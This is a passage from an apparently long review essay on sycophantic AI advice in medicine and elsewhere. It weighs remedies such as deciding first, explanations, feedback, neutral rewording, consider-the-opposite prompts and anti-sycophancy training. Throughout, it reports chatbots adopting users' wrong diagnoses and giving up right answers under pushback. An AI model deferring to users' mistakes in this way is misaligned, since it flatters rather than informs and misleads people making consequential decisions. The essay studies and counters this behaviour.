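We can learn little from this about cases where the AI agrees with a person's mistake. Buçinca and colleagues expected deciding before seeing the AI's advice to work especially well when the AI disagreed, because people would want to know why and would study the explanation. People don't have that reason to study it when the AI agrees. Thinking harder also helps less if the AI has selected the evidence, because selected evidence can mislead even the ideal reasoner in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*.

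Deciding first can even make matters worse with a chatbot. The simulated AI in the meal experiment never received people's first choices, but someone who has just settled on a diagnosis may well type it into the chat. In the earlier yes/no example, the AI endorsed four times as many mistakes when it saw the user's answers. A doctor could still decide first and avoid this harm by keeping the diagnosis out of the conversation.

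The other two obstacles do not require the user to commit to an answer. A 30-second wait gives a doctor time to notice his mistake before the AI agrees with it. A button that the user must press to see the AI's advice could help or harm, because someone who is sure of a wrong answer may never press it. He would then miss a correction if the AI is independent, or avoid having his mistake endorsed if it is sycophantic.

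### The medical case for deciding first

In the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Rosenbacke and colleagues recommended that physicians decide before seeing the AI's answer. They were responding to a debate over whether an AI can replace a second physician. Hendrik Kempt and Saskia Nagel had argued that it can, unless its conclusion differs significantly from the first physician's. Karin Jongsma and Martin Sand wanted a second human opinion whether or not the AI agreed. Rosenbacke and colleagues objected to treating agreement as a sign that no further check is needed, because false confirmations are so hard to detect.

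The melanoma data from the earlier section support that objection. A second physician who reviewed only disagreements would see 505 of the 1,508 cases, but none of the 150 in which the first physician and the AI were both wrong. The rule would work worse with the hypothetical sycophantic AI, because the number of shared mistakes that went unreviewed would rise to about 330.

Deciding first leaves a record of the physician's initial judgment, but it may also make the physician less willing to change a wrong one. In Rosenbacke's study of eleven physicians, one of the two habits most closely linked to errors was commitment bias, in which physicians clung to an initial wrong decision.

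Forming a hypothesis before seeing the AI's advice may also make people less likely to correct their mistakes. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but had minimal benefit afterwards. However, the trial that compared AI as a first and as a second opinion found no significant difference between the two, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

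### Explanations

An explanation should let people see where the advice goes wrong, but only if they examine it. According to *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced over-reliance across five studies with 731 participants only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes this in terms of costs and benefits: an explanation prevents blind acceptance if it makes checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. If a check always finds the mistake, it is worth making when:

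chance of being wrong × cost of being wrong > effort of checking

When the AI agrees, the user thinks they are less likely to be wrong. In the yes/no example, the user starts with a 40% chance of being wrong. If the AI agrees and the user treats its answer as independent, they will put that chance at 14%. Someone who was only just willing to check before would now check only if it were almost three times as easy. If the AI is sycophantic, the true chance is 36%, so checking is nearly as worthwhile as it was before they asked.

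The format of an explanation matters too. Spitzer and colleagues gave 101 radiologists in the United States 20 written cases with scans. They randomly assigned the radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of answer from GPT-4. The last column of the table shows how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI when it was wrong. The ranges cover answers with correct and incorrect explanations.

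| What GPT-4 supplied | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Matched GPT-4's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

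Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify the AI's errors. The comparison with the five-item list fits that conclusion. But radiologists matched the AI's wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw its reasoning as when they saw the diagnosis alone. Some of the gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step.

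An analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right still favoured the step-by-step format. But that format had no significant advantage among cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. The figures for wrong advice also come from only four to seven cases per format, and the formats did not all fail on the same cases.

The experiment cannot separate automation bias from false confirmation, because the radiologists did not record an initial diagnosis. GPT-4 also had no access to their opinions, so any false confirmation was coincidental.

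Whenever the step-by-step diagnosis was wrong, its explanation was wrong too. Spitzer and colleagues expected this, because the model is prompted for a rationale that leads to its diagnosis. If a sycophantic chatbot adopts a doctor's mistaken diagnosis of pneumonia, its reasoning will presumably lead to pneumonia as well, giving the doctor arguments for his own mistake. He will also have trouble finding the flaw because he already believes the conclusion. In Rosenbacke's interviews, physicians likewise trusted AI more when it explained itself, but when it confirmed a mistake, they seemed to trust it blindly with or without an explanation.

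A list of possible diagnoses looks like a better remedy for this problem, because a list headed by "pneumonia" could still mention a clot. In their comment on the melanoma experiment, Rosenbacke, Melhus and Stuckler suggested conformal prediction, which gives the clinician a range of possible diagnoses suited to the patient. The radiologists' results are a reason for caution, since most of them stuck with the first diagnosis on the list when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options made the list look complete. In three of the 20 cases, the list did include the correct diagnosis lower down, where a single diagnosis would have left it out.

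### Paying people to be right

Another way to encourage checking is to raise the cost of being wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested small payments in three of its five experiments. Participants got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong.

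In one of the experiments, 843 people answered questions with or without access to the model's advice. Some earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. A reminder of these terms appeared with every question.

| | No AI | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer, no payment | 32% | 2% |
| Declined to answer, payment | 41% | 8% |
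| Answered correctly, no payment | 28% | 11% |
| Answered correctly, payment | 27% | 16% |

Payment reduced the harm but did not remove it. Paid participants asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for unpaid participants, and gave more right answers. But paid participants with AI were still right far less often than people without AI. Results were similar when the advice appeared automatically.

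The unpaid groups provide good evidence of automation bias, even though nobody recorded a first answer. The researchers assigned people to the groups at random, so the drop from 28% to 11% means that the AI kept some people from answering correctly. It also led many people who would have said "I don't know" to give a wrong answer. The eight outcomes don't include that error because they assume that everyone starts with an answer.

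Payment might do much less for someone whose mistake the AI endorses. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants consulted other sources, so it is unclear whether payment works by making people check more or by making them follow the AI less. A doctor who only trusts the AI less and himself more will still prescribe antibiotics for the clot, so payment would help him only if it made him recheck his diagnosis.

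The drop in "I don't know" answers may also matter when the AI agrees with a mistake. A doctor who vaguely suspects pneumonia might order another test if the AI gave no advice. In one experiment, access to wrong advice raised unpaid participants' confidence from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale. Agreement from the AI might similarly make the doctor confident enough to settle on the diagnosis, though these experiments did not test that.

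Accountability is a related remedy. Marcoccia and colleagues cite work from 2000 by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, who found that people over-relied on automation less when they were accountable for their accuracy. But the effect depends on what people expect to answer for. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists deferred to the AI more when its results were kept on file. A record of agreement might also reassure a doctor who is wrong, because he could later point out that the AI had given the same answer.

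A remedy that leads people to consult AI less also has a drawback when the advice is useful on average, as it was in the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann. They caution that sycophancy may do more harm on questions tied to a person's identity or self-image.

### Telling people the right answers

Someone who learns the right answer after each decision can work out how far to trust an adviser. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do this. In the third experiment, 420 students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Of these students, 203 then discussed five of their answers with a chatbot, for up to five minutes per answer.

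The researchers told the chatbot which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. On the fifth, it always argued against a right answer that the student was highly confident in, so a student who switched answers showed automation bias in the narrow sense. Only some students learned the right answer after each conversation.

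| Chatbot's record on the first four questions | Switched to the wrong answer, with feedback | Switched to the wrong answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the chatbot's record made no significant difference. With feedback, students became much warier of a chatbot that had always been wrong. But feedback seems to have made students more vulnerable to a chatbot with a perfect record: 67% of those who received feedback gave up a right answer, compared with 38% of those who didn't. With roughly 50 students in each group, a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Feedback taught students how accurate the chatbot was overall, which is a poor guide when a usually accurate chatbot makes a mistake.

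Feedback also protected people less when they were unsure. On the last question of the first experiment, students had little confidence in their own answers, and 61% adopted the chatbot's answer even after seeing it make four mistakes in a row.

In the experiments, the chatbot agreed with each student on two of the first four questions. For students whose chatbot always argued for the wrong answer, both of those shared answers were mistakes. Jones and colleagues limit their main results to cases where the chatbot and student disagreed, so those results do not show whether feedback made students more suspicious of agreement. The agreement was also not sycophantic, because the researchers had assigned the chatbot its position.

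When people get no feedback, they may use agreement as a substitute. Jones and colleagues describe earlier work by Niccolò Pescetelli and Nick Yeung in which people learned to tell good advisers from bad without seeing the correct answers, by trusting those who confidently agreed with them. That method works if people are usually right on the questions where they and the adviser agree. It fails with a sycophantic AI, which can earn people's trust by agreeing with their mistakes.

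Feedback is therefore more promising than the other remedies, because a doctor can learn from it when he and the AI were both wrong. He would still have to track the cases where they agreed separately from the rest. In the yes/no example, a user who did so would find that those answers were right 64% of the time, compared with 86% for answers the independent AI agreed with. The user would need about 30 agreements with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Jones and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, feedback often comes late, has several possible causes or never comes.

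### Warnings and training

The simplest remedy is to warn people that the AI can be wrong. Jones and colleagues told participants that the adviser might not always be correct and asked them to think critically. In their second experiment, which gave no feedback and ended with a question that students were unsure of, about 90% still adopted the chatbot's answer. The experiment had no unwarned group for comparison, so the warning may have had some effect, but most people were still easy to persuade.

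When an AI agrees with someone's mistake, a warning that only makes them discount the agreement can keep the mistake from becoming entrenched, but the answer stays wrong. To help correct it, the warning would also have to prompt them to check the answer.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a more specific remedy, nudges that make physicians more aware of false confirmation. A hospital with good records could tell physicians how often the diagnosis is wrong when they and the AI initially agree. In the melanoma data, for instance, it was wrong in 15% of these cases, and with the hypothetical sycophantic AI it would be wrong in 26%. Physicians could use such figures to judge how much to rely on agreement from a particular system, but not to identify the cases in which it was misleading.

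Training can also teach people to ask better questions, which might change the advice itself. Cansu Koyuturk, Sabrina Guidotti and Dimitri Ognibene tested this in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* with 60 people who had little experience of chatbots. Participants ranked items by importance for survival in imagined emergencies, discussed their ranking with GPT-4o and then submitted a final ranking. They did this twice before the training and twice after.

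All 60 participants watched a short video about AI that included a warning about sycophancy. The control group then learned five general rules for writing clear prompts. The other group learned more about AI agreement and their own biases, and five strategies for countering them, including leaving personal assumptions out of prompts, asking for criticism and requesting evidence.

Advice and final rankings were worse when the assistant repeated more of a participant's errors, meaning items that did not belong in the experts' solution. On a scale from 0 to 1, advice that repeated all of these errors scored about 0.39 lower than advice that repeated none, other things equal, and final rankings scored about 0.09 lower.

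After the sycophancy training, the odds that the assistant put a participant's wrong item at exactly the rank the participant had given it were about three quarters lower than in the control group (odds ratio 0.26, 95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.73). But the training did not detectably reduce how often wrong items appeared anywhere in the advice, and it did not improve final rankings. Moving an item that is useless in a desert from second place to fourth is only a small improvement.

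The experiment was too small to show that training cannot reduce the repetition of errors. Its estimate is compatible with the odds of repeating an error either halving or more than doubling. Both groups had also heard about sycophancy, so the experiment tested the extra lessons, not the basic warning. Even the reduction in exact copying is uncertain, because the trained group's wrong items matched the assistant's more closely at the start, and some of the later fall could have been a return to normal.

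The table summarises the evidence on each remedy. "Tested" means that an experiment measured the effect, even if the result is uncertain.

| Remedy | Person right, AI wrong | Person wrong, AI agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | Tested: forcing methods, including this one, reduced over-reliance in one experiment, but three forcing methods failed in another | Inferred: no direct protection, and possible harm if the person tells the AI their answer |
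| Explanations | Tested: they help when checking is easy, and some formats do better than others | Inferred: they may supply reasons for the mistake |
| Payment for accuracy | Tested: people followed wrong advice less, but were still right less often than people without AI | Inferred: it helps only if it leads people to check |
| Feedback | Tested: it protects against an adviser with a bad record, but may increase trust in a good adviser's rare errors | Inferred: it can expose unreliable agreement after many cases |
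| General warning | Inferred: weak protection, since most people who received one still followed wrong advice | Inferred: it may reduce overconfidence but leaves the mistake in place |
| Training about sycophancy | Inferred: little effect, because it mainly teaches people to question agreement | Tested: less exact copying of errors, with no detectable change in overall repetition or final scores |

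## What does it take, and cost, to keep an AI's advice independent of the user?

If the doctor who suspected pneumonia had typed in only the symptoms, the AI could not have deferred to his opinion. Hiding the user's opinion is the only sure way to prevent deference, though developers and users can also try rewording it, or training or prompting the AI to resist it. But an AI that gives independent advice will also contradict users who are right, and one that disregards what its user says may miss something only the user knows.

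### Withholding the user's opinion

In the dental radiology experiment by Geduk and colleagues, mentioning a radiologist's wrong diagnosis lowered the five chatbots' average accuracy from 58.8% to 35.5%. Leaving the diagnosis out avoided that drop, but only because the diagnosis was always wrong. Correct diagnoses, which were not part of the experiment, would presumably have raised accuracy. If a doctor is usually right, withholding the diagnosis would help less on average and could even reduce accuracy.

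Once the AI has seen a wrong opinion, its stated confidence does not help users tell its right answers from its wrong ones. With the neutral prompt, the chatbots were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, by about 3.5 points out of 100 after adjustment. When the prompt included the radiologist's wrong diagnosis, the chatbots showed no detectable difference in confidence between right and wrong answers.

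### Telling the AI to form its own view first

A developer could try to keep an AI's advice independent by showing it the user's opinion but telling it to do its own analysis first. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a system built this way. The researchers customised GPT-4 with instructions to complete an independent analysis of a case before considering the physician's input, then compare the two and comment on where they agreed and disagreed. They randomly assigned 70 US physicians to use it in one of two ways on up to six written cases. One group gave the AI the case and could read its analysis before answering. The other group answered first, then gave the AI the case together with their answers.

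Graders scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Physicians who used AI as a first opinion scored 85%. Those who used it as a second opinion scored 75% with conventional resources, before consulting the AI, and 82% afterward. The AI alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract but 87% according to its results section.

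Seeing the AI's analysis first made no significant difference to the overall score, but it raised scores on the final diagnosis and next steps by 8.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

Telling the AI to work independently did not make it do so. After noticing a pattern in the transcripts, the researchers compared 29 cases in which the AI had received the physician's answers with 29 in which it had not. The AI's list included all three diagnoses from a physician who had worked on the same case in 48% of the first group and 3% of the second. All recommended next steps overlapped in 52% and 24% of cases, respectively. The lower figures show how often the AI and a physician agree when the AI hasn't seen the physician's answers, so most of the overlap in diagnoses came from seeing them.

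This was a small, unplanned analysis, and it does not show that the AI's advice got worse. The AI listed five diagnoses, so it could include all three of the physician's and still rank a better one first. But the AI was more accurate than the physicians, so any shift towards their answers probably lowered the quality of its advice. That may be one reason the first group made better final decisions. Another possible reason is that physicians in the second group had already committed to an answer.

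A stricter method is to have the AI answer before the user gives an opinion. This makes the first answer independent, but not later ones. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) had four small open-weight models answer questions, then had a user suggest a wrong answer and ask whether the model was sure. Three of the models abandoned between 50% and 74% of their right answers on average, and the fourth, Qwen3-8B, abandoned 17%. Answering first therefore protects reliably only if the software saves the AI's first answer and keeps it visible to the user.

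### Restating the question neutrally

Another option is to turn the user's opinion into a question. For *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues wrote 40 questions on debatable topics, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds. They turned each into ten assertions, which varied in how certain they sounded and whose view they expressed. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded, and two AI judges scored the responses for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

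Responses to questions showed almost no sycophancy. Responses to assertions scored higher by 24% of the scale, and the gap was larger when the user sounded certain. The researchers then tested ways to reduce sycophancy in responses to assertions. The table gives each reduction in the log-odds units of their statistical model, so only the relative sizes are easy to interpret.

| Change | Reduction in sycophancy |
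|---|---|
| A separate model rewrites the assertion as a question and passes on only the question | 1.68 |
| The same model rewrites the assertion as a question, then answers | 0.97 |
| The prompt tells the model not to be sycophantic | 0.62 |

The most effective change was the only one that hid the user's original wording from the model that answered. Changing "I believe" to "the user believes" had a smaller effect than the plain instruction.

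These figures do not show how many mistakes rewording would prevent, because the questions had no clear right answers and the judges scored flattery as well as agreement. Rewording can also leave the user's theory in the prompt. "Is this pneumonia?" asserts nothing but still mentions pneumonia, whereas "What is the most likely diagnosis?" does not. In Geduk's experiment, a prompt saying only that a finding "is thought to be associated with" the wrong diagnosis lowered the accuracy of all five chatbots.

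### Making the AI consider the opposite

If the AI has to see the opinion, a prompt can make it work out what it would have said had the user held the opposite view. Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, tested this on contested yes/no questions with six models. They measured sycophancy by comparing a model's answers when the user leaned towards yes and when the user leaned towards no:

*S* = log₁₀ [P(model answers yes | user leans yes) / P(model answers yes | user leans no)]

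A score of 0 means the user's leaning made no difference, and a score of 1 means the model's answer was yes ten times as often when the user favoured yes.

The prompt gave ten worked examples of a five-step routine. The model had to identify what the user was suggesting, answer as if the user had suggested the opposite, reason from general knowledge, answer while ignoring the user, and then decide. This brought most models' scores close to zero. When the user sounded certain, Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 1.40 (25 times as many yes answers) to 0.02 (almost no difference). A plain instruction not to be sycophantic was less reliable and made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic.

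The comparison is biased towards the longer prompt, because the routine let models reason in writing while the plain instruction made them answer in one word. Some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning rather than from considering the opposite. The routine also made one model overcorrect, so its answers still depended on the user's view. Claude Haiku 4.5 already leaned slightly against the user, and with the routine it scored −0.37 when the user sounded certain, which means it said yes less than half as often to users who favoured yes as to users who opposed it.

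The AI can also present the opposing case. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, some participants could read prepared arguments for both answers alongside the chatbot. They were still less accurate overall than the AI alone, but in an exploratory analysis, the arguments helped in the rare cases where the AI was wrong.

*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tried an AI devil's advocate in group decisions. Junior members described its effect on the outcome as subtle, and some doubted it was worth the mental effort. One said it had at least made them feel less alone in disagreeing.

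### Training against sycophancy

Developers can also try to train sycophancy out of the model. An early attempt, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), trained models on artificial examples in which the user's opinion had no bearing on the right answer. The models then repeated users' wrong answers less often. The method worked best when the training examples excluded claims the model could not classify correctly without the user's opinion.

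Newer methods reward several behaviours separately. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, rewarded models for resisting pressure, staying faithful to the supplied information, keeping a consistent position, avoiding unwarranted agreement and being factually correct. On an existing benchmark, this training made models up to 17 percentage points less sycophantic towards an answer suggested in the prompt, although it had not included that kind of pressure.

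Training a model to resist pushback may also make it keep its answer when there is good evidence against it. Ma and colleagues tested for this in two situations. When the model's first answer was right, the user pushed back without evidence. When it was wrong, the model received a note with evidence for the right answer. A good model should keep its answer in the first situation and change it in the second.

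When Llama-3.1-8B was trained to keep its right answers under pressure, the share of right answers it gave up on a fact-checking dataset fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the share of mistakes it corrected when shown evidence also fell, by 53.7 points. Adding examples of justified corrections to the training largely solved this problem in this case. The share of right answers the model gave up was then 26.4 points lower than before training, and the share of mistakes it corrected was 0.9 points higher.

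However, this combined training failed to improve both behaviours in seven of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen3-8B already resisted pressure fairly well, but training it only to resist pressure made it give way more often on all four datasets. The models had three to eight billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

Prompts have a similar side effect in larger models. Shapira and colleagues instructed four frontier models to resist the user's opinion. The instructions did not mention other sources, yet the models also became less willing to accept answers from experts, textbooks and lookup tools. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87. A lower sycophancy score is therefore weak evidence of better judgment unless the same test shows that the model still accepts well-supported corrections.

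### A second person when the AI disagrees

A more drastic solution is to keep the person and the AI from influencing each other at all. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, call their version a hybrid confirmation tree. A person and an AI judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie.

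Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary AI advice using ten existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfake videos and criminal reoffending. They simulated the tree by combining the AI's answers with those of every possible pair of people who had judged the same case without AI, rather than running it with live participants.

The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points in the pooled data. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. In five datasets that allowed the comparison, the weakest third of decision-makers gained 8 points over ordinary advice and the strongest third gained 1.9.

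The tree did better because people were reluctant to accept valid corrections. When a person's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, the person switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time, whereas a tie-breaker chose it 71% of the time. But when the AI was wrong, the tree did about 12 points worse. People whose first answer was right kept it 80% of the time after wrong advice, while tie-breakers chose the right answer only 47% of the time, presumably because the cases that misled the AI also misled people.

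The tree rules out sycophantic confirmation, because the AI never learns the first person's answer. It does nothing about coincidental confirmation, because if the person and the AI make the same mistake, nobody reviews it before it becomes the final decision. In the earlier yes/no example, people are right 60% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 questions, the tree accepts 560 shared answers, of which 80 are wrong. The tie-breaker settles the other 440 and gets 264 right, so the final accuracy is 74.4%.

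In this example, letting the second person overrule shared answers would increase the number of mistakes. A person who is right 60% of the time would object to 48 of the 80 shared mistakes, but also to 192 of the 480 shared correct answers. A hospital could still estimate how often shared answers are wrong by reviewing a sample of them, provided the reviewer is more reliable than the people who gave those answers.

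The tree depends on the AI answering independently of the first person. If the AI saw that person's answer and switched to it in three of every four cases where it would have disagreed, the tree would accept 320 mistakes instead of 80, and its accuracy would fall to 63.6%. Even with an independent AI, a tree is not always the best arrangement. In this example, the AI is so much better than the tie-breaker that always following the AI would give 80% accuracy. The tree also did worse than AI advice with explanations in three of 16 comparisons. All three involved fake hotel reviews, which people could barely tell from real ones.

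### When agreement prevents mistakes

Independent advice repairs some errors and causes others. Whether an AI that sides with the user does more harm than good depends on four quantities:

- *W* is the number of cases where the user is wrong and the AI's own answer is right.
- *R* is the number of cases where the user is right and the AI's own answer is wrong.
- The repair rate, *a*, is the share of the *W* cases in which the AI's objection leads the user to the right answer.
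- The loss rate, *b*, is the share of the *R* cases in which the AI's objection leads the user to a wrong one.

Suppose the AI sides with the user in a share *s* of both kinds of case. It then forgoes *s* × *W* × *a* repairs and avoids *s* × *R* × *b* losses, so the change in the number of errors is:

extra errors = *s* × (*W* × *a* − *R* × *b*)

Agreement does net harm only if *W* × *a* is greater than *R* × *b*. The two rates should include only the changes that the objection causes, so the changes physicians made even when the AI agreed with them must be subtracted. For the melanoma experiment, this gives a repair rate of 0.43 and a loss rate of 0.37.

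In Berger's datasets, an AI that agreed with people more often would have led to more errors on average. Out of 1,000 decisions, the AI correctly contradicted the person in about 210 and wrongly in about 130. People accepted 34% of the correct contradictions and gave up 20% of their right answers when the AI wrongly contradicted them. If the AI had instead agreed with them in half of the cases where it contradicted them, they would have corrected about 36 fewer errors and avoided about 13 new ones, a net increase of about 23 errors. These rates may include some changes that people would have made without the AI.

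The result reverses if the AI is a weak adviser. Suppose that out of 1,000 yes/no cases, only the AI is right in 100, only the user is right in 300, both are right in 500, and both are wrong in 100. With the melanoma rates, an AI that sides with the user in half of their disagreements gives up about 22 repairs but avoids about 56 losses, so the user makes about 34 fewer errors.

| Out of 1,000 cases | Independent AI | AI that sides with the user in half of disagreements |
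|---|---|---|
| AI agrees with the user | 600 | 800 |
| AI's answer is right | 600 | 700 |
| User's mistakes repaired | 43 | 22 |
| User's right answers lost | 111 | 56 |
| Final decisions that are right | 732 | 766 |

Sycophancy reduces the number of mistakes here, but the user would have been right in 800 cases without the AI. More generally, if agreement leaves people's answers as they would have been without advice, *W* × *a* − *R* × *b* is also the number of errors that independent advice prevents compared with no AI. Giving way equally often in both kinds of case can therefore reduce errors only when the AI's independent advice does more harm than good. It is then better to stop consulting the AI, or to teach users to give its objections less weight.

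Sycophancy also makes such an AI harder to identify. In the table, its measured accuracy rises from 60% to 70% because it copies right answers from the user, and its rate of agreement with the user rises from 60% to 80%. Someone who looked only at those figures might think the AI had improved and deserved more trust. If users then deferred to it more often when it still disagreed with them, they would give up more of their right answers.

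The calculation counts all errors as equally bad and leaves out changes in confidence. If missing a blood clot is ten times as bad as doing an unnecessary scan, a hospital might accept several more unnecessary scans for each missed clot that independent advice prevents.

### What the AI loses by ignoring the user

A user's message often mixes opinions with facts that the AI cannot get elsewhere. The doctor who suspects pneumonia may have heard crackling in one lung or know that the patient's wife had pneumonia last week. Either fact should make the AI more inclined to answer "pneumonia". His suspicion adds little if he has already reported everything it is based on, so he should tell the AI the facts without mentioning what he suspects.

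Facts and conclusions are not always easy to separate. An experienced doctor may sense that a patient is seriously ill without being able to say why, so her opinion contains information that her list of symptoms does not. If she hides her opinion from the AI, she can still use that information by weighing the AI's answer against her own. But Berger's results suggest that people often do this badly. An AI might do it better if it were told how reliable her opinions are.

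AI models don't reliably give users' information the right weight either. Ma and colleagues gave models the same evidence either as a reference note or as something the user thought. When the evidence came from the user, all four models corrected fewer of their mistakes, by 7 to 15 percentage points on average. Some of that difference is reasonable, since a reference work is usually more reliable than a user's recollection. But three of these models also gave up at least half of their right answers when a user questioned them without offering evidence.

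Complete independence may be unnecessary when little is at stake. The baseline chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested usually had information about which way people were leaning, but it still made their answers more accurate on tasks with a right answer.

For more important decisions, the AI could answer twice. The software would first give it only the facts and save its answer. The user would then add an opinion and the reasons for it, and the AI would answer again and name any new fact that had changed its answer. If the answer changed but the user had added only an opinion, the user would have reason to suspect the second answer and could still see the first on the screen.

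This would take more time, and the user's opinion could still influence the first answer through the facts they choose to give, just as the doctors' questions could shape the advice in the copilot trial.
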